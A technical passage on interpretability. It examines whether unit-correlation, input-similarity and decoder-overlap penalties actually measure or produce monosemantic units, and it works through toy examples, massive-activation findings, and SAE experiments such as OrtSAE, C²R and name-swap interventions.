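A defender of the proxy could reply that the correlation between units should be compared with the correlation between their concepts, not with zero. Subtracting the concept correlation from the unit correlation gives 0.46 − 0.46 = 0 for the clean mammal and dog units. Under full absorption, it gives −0.10 − 0.46 = −0.56, which correctly indicates a problem. For units A and B in the first example, the concepts are independent, so the difference is 0.45, which also correctly indicates a problem.

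But one must know which concept each unit is supposed to represent and how often those concepts occur together. This requires inputs with concept labels, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary. With labels, a simpler test is to compare each unit with its own concept, which requires no second unit. In the hierarchy example, the correlation between the parent latent and the presence of a mammal falls from 1 to 0.84 under full absorption.

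Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, use labels in a way that allows for co-occurrence. A unit that perfectly tracks the shape of a banana also carries information about colour, because most bananas are yellow. They therefore ask whether the unit reveals anything about other factors once the value of its own factor is known. In symbols, unit $Z_j$ should satisfy

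$$I(Z_j;\, \tilde{Y}_i \mid Y_i) = 0$$

where $Y_i$ is the unit's own factor, $\tilde{Y}_i$ stands for all the others, and $I$ is the information that one variable gives about another. The clean mammal unit passes with respect to dogs. The absorbed one fails, because its silence on a text about a mammal reveals that the mammal is a dog. This amounts to 0.16 bits per text on average. Unlike a test for zero correlation, this criterion accepts the correlated clean units and rejects the absorbed one.

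Inferring the expected correlations without labels is risky. One method is to treat a latent as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other does. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of two latents that seem to be children of the same parent by this kind of measure. One shares the parent's meaning, but the other represents a completely different concept despite a coverage score of 0.98. A latent that fires on 98% of all inputs would score about 0.98 as a parent of any latent that is independent of it. Word counts are more reliable where the concepts are words, but someone still has to establish which unit stands for which word, and there is nothing comparable to count for a concept such as sarcasm.

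Even if we knew exactly how concepts co-occur, finding units with matching correlations would not show that the units are monosemantic. Whitening monosemantic units, rotating them and then restoring their original covariance produces units with the same correlations, but most of the resulting units respond to several concepts.

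## Does the reported number describe units or inputs?

The feature decorrelation that Yan and colleagues report for Llama is one minus the similarity between inputs, so it compares inputs, whereas monosemanticity is a property of units.

DecPO's penalty, $\|zz^\top - I\|_F^2$, acts on pairs of rows of $z$, but Yan and colleagues don't give the shape of $z$, so the rows could be units or inputs. They call $zz^\top$ the feature correlation matrix, which suggests units, but they also write that the penalty encourages a larger margin between different inputs.

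### Identical units with different scores

Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, and another has an activation of 1 on computer code and 0 otherwise. A sample of three French texts and one piece of code gives the activation vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other three 0, so the average is 0.50. With two texts of each kind, only two pairs match and the average is 0.33. Feature decorrelation therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although the units have not changed.

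In a large sample, the average cosine for clean units like these equals the chance that two random texts share a concept. It is 0.5 for two equally common concepts and 0.1 for ten, so scores from different datasets are not comparable. This matters less for the effect of DPO (preference tuning), because Yan and colleagues compare the original and tuned models on texts from the same dataset.

A second problem is that rotating the axes doesn't change that comparison. After a 45-degree rotation, every French text has the vector (0.71, 0.71) and every piece of code has (−0.71, 0.71). The first unit now rises on French and falls on code, and the second has the same activation on both. Both units have become polysemantic, but the average cosines are the same because a rotation preserves the angles between vectors.

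| | Clean units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Input similarity, three French and one code | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Input similarity, two of each | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unit correlation (uncentred), three French and one code | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unit correlation (uncentred), two of each | 0 | 0 |

A rotation never changes input similarity. The rotation here does change unit correlation in the unbalanced sample, but not when the sample is balanced.

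### What the average cosine measures

Scale each of $N$ activation vectors to length 1, and let $m$ be the average of the scaled vectors $z_n$. Then

$$1 - \overline{\cos} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big(1 - \|m\|^2\big) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_n \|z_n - m\|^2$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine over all pairs of different inputs. Feature decorrelation is thus exactly the total variance of the scaled vectors, added up over all units. It measures how widely the vectors spread around their average, but not which units the spread comes from or what those units respond to.

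Researchers who study the geometry of language models call the opposite of this spread anisotropy. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) follows Ethayarajh in defining anisotropy as the expected cosine between randomly chosen tokens. Feature decorrelation is one minus this number, apart from the choice of tokens or whole texts.

Filus and Pokuciński found average cosines for the image encoders CLIP and DINOv3 that correspond to feature decorrelations of 0.48 and 0.93, but they don't conclude from this that DINOv3 has more monosemantic units.

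The average cosine can also miss a collapse into few dimensions. If half of the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), they span only one dimension, but the positive and negative cosines cancel and the average over a large sample is close to zero. Averaging the squared cosines avoids this. For a large sample spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular dimensions, the average squared cosine is about $1/k$, so it is 1 in this example.

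### A few very large activations

A cosine is a sum with one term per unit, so one can calculate each unit's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four older language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 units contributed 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single unit contributed more than 99%.

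These dimensions also affected which tokens had high cosine similarity. After removing one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only about 5% of the variance in the original ones. Yet in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the cosine depended mostly on a few dimensions, setting those dimensions to zero hardly changed the models' predictions.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found even more extreme values in Llama-2-7B, the model for which Yan and colleagues report feature decorrelation. From layer 2 to layer 30, two fixed coordinates of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer, average about 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, while a typical activation is about 0.2. Two such vectors would have a cosine above 0.999 even if their other 4,094 coordinates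 were unrelated and had a typical size of 1.

These massive activations matter to the model but carry almost no information about the input. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing each activation with its average over many texts left accuracy unchanged. The activations therefore act as constants, which make texts look alike without representing anything the texts have in common.

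*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) found that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP layer controls whether a token develops massive activations. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model. A cosine that depends on tokens with massive activations could therefore change a great deal if training shifted that coordinate.

Yan and colleagues record activations inside the MLP, not the hidden state, so these findings don't carry over directly. However, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that massive activations in Llama-3-8B first appear inside the MLP of layer 2, in the product of the gate and the second linear map. Yan and colleagues record the second map's output before this multiplication. That output may therefore contain unusually large values in this layer, but neither paper reports its size separately.

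Later layers have a different problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive activation has formed, the first token's hidden state has nearly the same direction for every input. The normalisation step before each MLP shrinks this vector but should largely preserve its direction, so the linear map that follows would produce similar activations for the first token of every text. In Llama, the first token is normally a start-of-text marker, and its activations are identical for every text because later tokens can't affect them.

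How much this affects the score depends on how one combines a text's tokens into a single vector, which Yan and colleagues don't specify. For example, in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the hidden states of all tokens and got a cosine of almost 1.000 for nearly any pair of words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. Getting meaningful similarities required leaving out the first token.

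Averaging also makes longer texts look more alike, because the differences between tokens cancel out. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part of the same length. Two single tokens then have a cosine of about 0.5, while the averages of two 100-token texts have a cosine of about 0.99. Comparing only the last tokens would avoid this, but the score would then describe a single position in each text.

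### Centring and standardising

A unit with a large constant activation can hide almost all the differences between inputs. If we add a third unit that has an activation of 10 on every text to the clean French and code units, the vectors for the two kinds of text become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.99. With two texts of each kind, feature decorrelation falls from 0.67 to 0.007, although the first two units are as clean as before.

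Subtracting the average vector removes the constant, but it also removes nearly everything that the average cosine measures. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine is always

$$\overline{\cos} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

With 1,000 texts, the average cosine after centring is −0.001 regardless of what the units respond to. In the example with French and code, which has two texts of each kind, the average is −0.33 with or without the third unit. Anyone who centres the data therefore has to average the squares or absolute values of the cosines instead.

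Centring also doesn't help with units whose activations vary widely. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines between word representations with human ratings of the words' similarity. Subtracting the average improved the agreement for most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still dominated because of their high variance. Standardising, which also divides each unit by its standard deviation, was the most reliable correction. It improved agreement almost everywhere except in BERT's early layers.

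Cárdenas Piepereit's results suggest that the problem persists in newer models. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similarly two models represent the same inputs, was only 0.013 to 0.015 for the middle layers of two trained models, but 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions with random weights, which had learned nothing in common. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal in centred kernel alignment to a few very large dimensions in the trained models.

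Standardising makes input similarity a better measure of how the whole layer responds to different inputs, but not a better measure of monosemanticity. If two independent concepts have equal variance, two units that each represent one concept give the same standardised similarities as the pair rotated by 45 degrees, in which each unit mixes both concepts.

### Penalties on inputs and on units

The choice of inputs over units may matter less than it seems, because penalties on the two are closely related. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed this for image encoders. Researchers had treated training methods that push the vectors of different images apart as a separate family from methods that decorrelate the units. Yan and colleagues cite the paper when they introduce their penalty.

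Let $Z$ have one row for each of $N$ inputs and one column for each of $d$ units. The matrix $ZZ^\top$ then compares inputs, and $Z^\top Z$ compares units. Expanding the two penalties gives

$$\|ZZ^\top - I_N\|_F^2 = \|ZZ^\top\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top) + N$$

$$\|Z^\top Z - I_d\|_F^2 = \|Z^\top Z\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Z^\top Z) + d$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both traces equal the sum of all squared activations. The first terms are also equal, because one can move a factor from the front of a product to the back without changing its trace:

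$$\|ZZ^\top\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top ZZ^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Z^\top Z Z^\top Z) = \|Z^\top Z\|_F^2$$

The penalties therefore differ only by the constant $N - d$, so training on either has the same effect. This means it may not matter which of the two matrices DecPO uses, as long as both versions normalise the activations the same way. If every activation vector has length 1, the first penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different inputs.

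Garrido and colleagues also tested the link in practice. They changed a method that decorrelates units so that it pushed inputs apart instead, and kept most other details the same. The encoders reached 68.00% accuracy on ImageNet with the penalty on units and 67.92% with the penalty on inputs.

The penalty on units depends on how active each unit is as well as on the correlation between units. For the clean French and code units with two texts of each kind, the penalty on inputs is 4 and the penalty on units is 2. The units never fire together, so the whole 2 comes from the diagonal of $Z^\top Z$, which measures each unit's activity. With three French texts and one piece of code, the penalties rise to 6 and 4 only because the French unit fires more often.

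Garrido and colleagues account for this by leaving out the diagonals:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (Z^\top Z)_{ij}^2 + \sum_{i} \|u_i\|^4 = \sum_{n \neq m} (ZZ^\top)_{nm}^2 + \sum_n \|z_n\|^4$$

Here $u_i$ is the column of activations for unit $i$, and $z_n$ is the row for input $n$. The two sums of off-diagonal entries differ by a constant only if the rows and columns both have fixed lengths. If only the rows have length 1, the sum of $\|u_i\|^4$ over all units can range from $N^2/d$ to $N^2$. For 1,000 inputs and the 11,008 units in one of Llama-2-7B's MLP layers, the range is 91 to 1,000,000.

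In the image encoders that Garrido and colleagues examined, the sum was less than ten times its lower limit, which it reaches when all units are equally active. A few dominant units would raise it towards its upper limit, so the link could be much weaker in a language model with outlier dimensions.

The result also concerns squared cosines, while feature decorrelation uses unsquared ones, so the two can rank layers in opposite orders. If two texts have the vector (1, 0) and two have (−1, 0), only one unit is ever active. The average cosine between texts is −0.33, which gives a feature decorrelation of 1.33, twice the 0.67 of the clean French and code units. But the penalty on inputs is 12, compared with 4 for the clean units.

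Garrido and colleagues write that methods based on plain cosines "cannot be easily linked" to their squared criterion, but they show that two such methods end up with cosines that average zero and have a variance of only $1/d$. That result applies to encoders trained to push inputs apart, and DPO's loss has no term that does this.

Neither penalty would measure monosemanticity even if the link were exact, because both have the same value for clean units as for any rotated mixture of them. Rotating the axes replaces $Z$ with $ZR$. This leaves $ZZ^\top$ unchanged and turns $Z^\top Z$ into $R^\top Z^\top Z R$, which is equally far from the identity matrix.

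### Another reading of the effect of preference tuning

The rise in feature decorrelation after DPO may mean only that tuning spread the activation vectors for different inputs apart. DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another to the same prompt, so the model has to distinguish texts that it may previously have treated alike. Larger differences between their activations would raise the score even if no unit came to represent fewer concepts.

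A smaller shared component would have the same effect. In the example with a constant third unit, suppose tuning lowers the constant from 10 to 5 and changes nothing else. Feature decorrelation rises from 0.007 to 0.026, almost four times its original value, even though the French and code units respond exactly as before.

More varied activations could also improve a model without making its units more monosemantic. Shi and colleagues set some coordinates of the attention input to zero, choosing those that tend to amplify the fixed direction of massive activations. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points without further training. They attribute the gains to attention adapting better to each input, not to any change in what single units represent.

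This reading does not explain the results for GPT-2, where Yan and colleagues used a proxy based on weights and found a rise in the earlier layers. That proxy does not use activations, so the spread of activations cannot affect it directly. The GPT-2 results may therefore be separate evidence for greater monosemanticity, but they cannot show what caused the change in Llama.

Yan and colleagues did not count the concepts per unit. Counting them in both the original and DPO-trained versions of Llama, on the same labelled texts, would decide between the two readings. For each layer, one would also measure feature decorrelation without the first token and the average squared cosine after standardising the units.

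If DPO makes units more monosemantic, the average number of concepts per unit should fall, especially in the layers where feature decorrelation rises most. If DPO only spreads activations apart, feature decorrelation should rise while that average stays about the same. As a control, one could count again after applying the same random rotation to both models' activations. If the count fell only on the original axes, that would show that DPO had changed what single units represent, which feature decorrelation cannot detect.

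## Does pushing correlation down make units more monosemantic?

Penalties on overlap or correlation have made units less redundant and easier to change one at a time, but they have not clearly made them more monosemantic. Researchers wanted a proxy partly as a training target, and low correlation can serve as one only if reducing it also raises direct measures of monosemanticity. Yan and colleagues did not test this for DecPO, their decorrelation penalty for language models, but several experiments on autoencoders have come closer to testing it.

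### Penalising similar decoder directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with a penalty on the overlap $o_{ij}$ between decoder directions. For each of the $h$ latents, the penalty takes the highest cosine with any other latent and squares it:

$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i} \Big(\max_{j \neq i}\, o_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The penalty pushes each latent away only from its nearest neighbour, whereas $c_{dec}$ averages over all pairs. In practice, the penalty also doesn't apply to negative cosines, because the highest cosine among thousands of directions is almost always positive.

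An SAE with 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion pairs, too many to compare at every training step. Korznikov and colleagues randomly divide the latents into eight groups at each step and compare them only within groups, which leaves an eighth of the pairs. Any two latents land in the same group about once in eight steps, so the penalty still reaches every pair during training. A faster version applies the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight. Training this version takes 11% longer than training without the penalty, or 4% longer with 64 groups.

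The main experiments in *OrtSAE* (ICLR 2026) used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The penalty cut the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour by a factor of 2.7, close to the value for random directions. The paper reports 65% less feature absorption, 15% less "composition" (explained below) and 9% more distinct features. The SAEs also did 6% better on a benchmark that deletes latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from a profession classifier. Results on other tasks were about the same, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

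The penalty did not improve interpretability. GPT-4o-mini explained each of 1,000 latents using up to ten of its strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict which of 100 new sequences would activate the latent. Its predictions were similarly accurate with and without the penalty at every L0 tested, from 25 to 130.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. A latent in the ordinary SAE fired only on the token "Queen", but its decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE directions, one from a latent for "Queen" and one from a latent for royal titles. So when the ordinary latent fired, it also added the broader concept of royalty to the SAE's output. The penalty moved that concept to a separate latent. This is an improvement, but a test of when latents fire can't detect it.

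### How much of the improvement is built in

Korznikov and colleagues measure composition by training a second SAE to rebuild the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE has a quarter as many latents and uses about four of them for each direction. If it rebuilds the directions well, the directions probably share parts, as a direction for "red square" would with directions for "red" and "square".

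This score depends only on decoder directions, so the penalty acts on it almost directly. Suppose many directions have a component $\gamma$ along the same concept direction $g$. A single latent in the second SAE that points along $g$ can then account for a fraction $\gamma^2$ of each direction's squared length. Removing $g$ from these directions lowers both the cosines and the composition score, regardless of what the latents respond to.

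The figure for distinct features has a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues count a latent as distinct if its cosine with every latent of the other SAE is below 0.2. By this test, 9% of OrtSAE's latents were distinct, compared with 1.5% of the ordinary SAE's. But a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would almost certainly pass, since its cosines with other directions are typically about 0.02. Being distinct therefore doesn't show that a latent represents a concept the other SAE missed.

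The fall in absorption is stronger evidence, because the absorption test looks at which latents fire on which words. Even so, overlap did not rank the SAEs correctly. Korznikov and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents and require the smaller groups to reconstruct the input without the rest. This encourages the first groups to learn broad concepts, but it puts no penalty on overlap. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, the results were:

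| SAE | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

OrtSAE had the least overlap but about six times as much absorption as the Matryoshka SAE. The order was the same in Llama-3-8B. Less absorption also doesn't quite mean more monosemanticity, since a latent for words that start with S doesn't gain a second concept by failing to fire on "short".

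### Penalising overlap between active latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, lower overlap by another route. They also find each latent's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, but they weight the squared cosine by how active the two latents are:

$$\big(\max(0,\, o_{ij})\big)^2\,\big(\|a_i\| + \|a_j\|\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations on all the inputs in a batch, and $\|a_i\|$ is its Euclidean length.

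The earlier example of mammals and dogs shows how this counteracts absorption. Absorption lowered the sum of the activations there, but it raises the sum of these lengths. Suppose 20 of 100 texts mention a mammal, and five of those 20 mention a dog. The lengths add up to $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{5} = 6.71$ for the clean latents and $\sqrt{15} + \sqrt{10} = 7.04$ under full absorption with decoder directions of length 1.

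Partial absorption is harder to prevent. In this example, the sum of the lengths is lowest, at 6.51, when the dog latent has absorbed about 37% of the mammal direction. The penalty therefore also needs the cosine factor, which makes it zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of the lengths rises with absorption only above a certain threshold, and 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked were above it.

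They then varied only the strength of the penalty. Their composition score is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, so the penalty targets it directly. They measured interpretability by how accurately GPT-5-mini predicts activations from explanations.

| Penalty strength | Composition | Absorption | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 0.199 | 0.920 |
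| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.193 | 0.929 |
| 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.924 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.917 |

Overlap fell with each increase in the penalty, while interpretability rose at first and then returned to about where it started. Each row comes from one training run, and the interpretability score covers only 128 latents, so the peak at a penalty strength of 0.5 could be partly chance. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison between no penalty and a strength of 5 with five random seeds. Overlap fell from 0.333 to 0.099, but average interpretability was 0.931 with and without the penalty.

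Single runs with other models, layers and training data were slightly more favourable. C²R scored higher than the ordinary BatchTopK SAE in four of five comparisons, and its average over all five was 1.2 percentage points higher. OrtSAE, which penalises the cosines without weighting them by activity, averaged 0.4 points lower than the ordinary SAE. Any small gain from C²R may therefore come from its effect on activations and not from lower overlap.

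C²R also raised interpretability from 0.876 to 0.923 in a TopK SAE and from 0.676 to 0.758 in a variant that allows negative activations. These are the largest gains in the paper, but each comes from a single pair of runs. A TopK SAE trained on twice as much data scored 0.920 without a penalty, so the low starting score probably explains some of the first gain.

When Jin and colleagues removed parts of their method, interpretability and overlap rose together. Without the cosine factor, interpretability reached 0.987, the highest score they report for any SAE, but composition was 0.433 and reconstruction was much worse. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours gave an interpretability of 0.949 and a composition of 0.566. These results contradict the proxy, but they show that an interpretability score can rise while an SAE becomes less useful.

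### Cleaner interventions with the same concepts

Miller and colleagues had a different reason to penalise overlap. They wanted to change one latent without disturbing the others. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of decoder directions $w_k$ of length 1, and that one reads each latent by taking the dot product with its direction. Adding $\delta$ to latent $j$ changes the vector by $\delta w_j$, so the reading of latent $k$ changes by $\delta\,(w_k \cdot w_j)$. The total squared spill-over onto the other latents is

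$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (w_k \cdot w_j)^2$$

Averaged over all $h$ latents, this equals $\delta^2 (h-1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average squared cosine between different directions. Miller and colleagues multiply $\delta^2 (h-1)\mu$ by a constant and add a term for the interference present before the intervention. The result is their upper limit on the unintended change in the model's output.

The Welch bound limits how far training can reduce the spill-over. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, $(h-1)\mu$ is at least 27.4. Even with the best possible directions, the squared spill-over is 27 times the square of the intended change, though it is spread thinly over all the other latents. An SAE that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of it.

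This calculation doesn't depend on what the latents represent. Two latents can have perpendicular directions and still each mix French and cooking, as in the 45-degree rotation. Changing one doesn't affect the other's reading, so the spill-over is zero, but changing either one alters both French and cooking. Low overlap therefore isolates latents from one another, whether or not each represents one concept.

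Miller and colleagues placed an existing SAE after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2b. They fine-tuned the SAE with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions, using 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems.

They found 12 latents that stood for male first names and replaced each one with every other in 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 tests. The aim was for the model to solve the same problem with the new name. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers with no penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The penalty did not significantly change how often the model solved the problem. Name swaps also worked better with the penalty in a smaller Llama model.

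Interpretability again did not change significantly with penalty strength. A Llama model wrote an explanation for each latent and then chose which of five excerpts the explanation fitted best. It was right 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test used 300 explanations. If that was the number for each SAE, the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about eight percentage points.

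Each latent that Miller and colleagues report represented the same concept at every penalty strength. They conclude that the penalty changes how latents' directions relate to one another but not the concepts they represent. If so, overlap can fall substantially without any change in monosemanticity.

The evidence on isolation is also more mixed than the name swaps suggest. Decoder overlap fell steadily as the penalty grew, but swapping names disturbed the rest of the answer more with the two weaker penalties than with no penalty. Only the strongest penalty reduced the disturbance, and it also cut the number of latents the SAE used by about a third. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having fewer latents to interfere with.

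### Penalising correlation between units

The experiments so far penalised overlap between directions. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) directly penalised correlation between units, in a 64-unit network with no decoder, trained on images of handwritten digits. The main term in its loss rewards having at least one unit that matches each image, and a second term stops units from becoming constant. The third term is the decorrelation penalty $\|R - I\|_F^2$, where $R$ is the matrix of Pearson correlations between units.

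Without the decorrelation penalty, the sum of squared correlations was 1,875, or a typical correlation of 0.68 between two units, and most units were near copies of one another. With the penalty, the sum was 29 and the typical correlation 0.08. These units looked like whole digits, often with several for the same digit, such as upright and slanted versions of 1. A classifier using them recognised 93.4% of digits, compared with 90.3% for one using a standard SAE of the same width.

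The penalty clearly removed duplicates. Whether it also made each unit more monosemantic is uncertain, because Oursland compares the units' images with those from a standard SAE, not the same network without the penalty.

In another of Oursland's tests, a network trained without the main term had almost the same correlation score as one trained with the full loss (28 instead of 29), but its units behaved differently. Oursland describes the result as whitening, whereas the full loss produces soft clustering.

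Rotation can even lower the correlation while making units less monosemantic. Suppose one unit detects Christmas and another detects December, both concepts are equally common, and their correlation is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the units with their sum and difference, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0, so the penalty disappears. But the first unit now responds to both concepts, and the second unit's activation rises for Christmas and falls for December.

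An SAE has less freedom to do this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that sparsity removes much of the rotational symmetry, because only some choices of axes leave most units inactive. So a decorrelation penalty is riskier for ordinary neurons with dense activations, such as those DecPO targets, than for SAE latents.

### When related concepts should overlap

A penalty can also separate directions that a model really does place close together. The measurements on WordNet concepts suggested a cosine of about 0.37 between typical sibling concepts such as "dog" and "cat". If a penalty forces the two decoder directions to be perpendicular, each has to turn by about 11 degrees. The direction for "dog" is then

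$$f_{dog} = 0.98\, w_{dog} + 0.19\, w_{cat}$$

To rebuild "dog" exactly, the SAE would have to activate the cat latent at 0.19 on every text about dogs, which would make that latent less monosemantic. Otherwise it loses about 3.5% of the squared length of the "dog" vector. A third latent for what dogs and cats have in common could avoid both problems, and OrtSAE is meant to encourage this outcome. But this requires another active latent on each input, which a low L0 may not allow.

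*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds such a structure into the SAE. It represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and the "corgi" latent can fire only when the "dog" latent does. It also penalises overlap between one broad latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, to discourage several latents from representing the same concept.

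Muchane and colleagues say they are unsure whether the penalty achieves this. They compared versions with and without it on the vectors that Gemma-2-2b uses to score next tokens, by reading the words that activated each latent most. The penalty did not seem necessary for interpretability or hierarchy, but they kept it because it reduced the number of latents that never fire. The comparison was informal and had no scores, but it agrees with the numerical results for OrtSAE and those from Miller and colleagues.

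Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that C²R may suppress latents that represent different things but have moderately similar directions. Their penalty applies whether two directions are close because the SAE has duplicated a concept or because the model uses similar directions for different concepts.

### The missing test

A more decisive experiment would vary only the penalty's strength and score the same units with several direct measures. The sweep by Jin and colleagues varies only the penalty, but it has one run per setting and uses a single interpretability score, which starts above 0.9 and so has little room to improve. Miller and colleagues follow the same latents across penalties, but they also retrain the language model around each SAE.

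*MetaSAEs* (2026) comes close to testing this in another way. It trains SAEs with a penalty on how easily their latents break down into simpler parts, alongside controls with the same architecture but no penalty, all at the same L0. The latents fired together less as the penalty grew, and the paper also reports better automated interpretability scores. However, its measure of firing together is a form of unit correlation. The paper acknowledges that a latent can score better on interpretability just by becoming narrower, but argues from patterns of co-firing that its latents did split into parts.

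To run the missing test, researchers could fine-tune several copies of one SAE with different penalties, keeping the language model and L0 fixed, and track each latent across the copies by its index. People who don't know which penalty produced a latent would judge its examples, and a ranking test such as DAME would check its explanation on new text. Testing the latent on labelled concepts would show whether it responds to more than one. Repeating the training on artificial data, where every concept is known, would let researchers count exactly how many concepts each latent responds to.

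The test would need far more latents than existing tests have used. At the accuracy Miller and colleagues found, reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,500 explanations for each penalty strength. The test would also need a control with a different penalty, such as weight decay, to show that any gain comes from lower overlap and not from regularisation in general.

If low overlap makes latents more monosemantic, the direct scores should rise as the penalty grows, at least until the penalty starts to separate concepts that the model represents with similar directions. If redundancy falls but the direct scores stay flat, the penalty helps remove duplicates and isolate interventions but doesn't make units more monosemantic.
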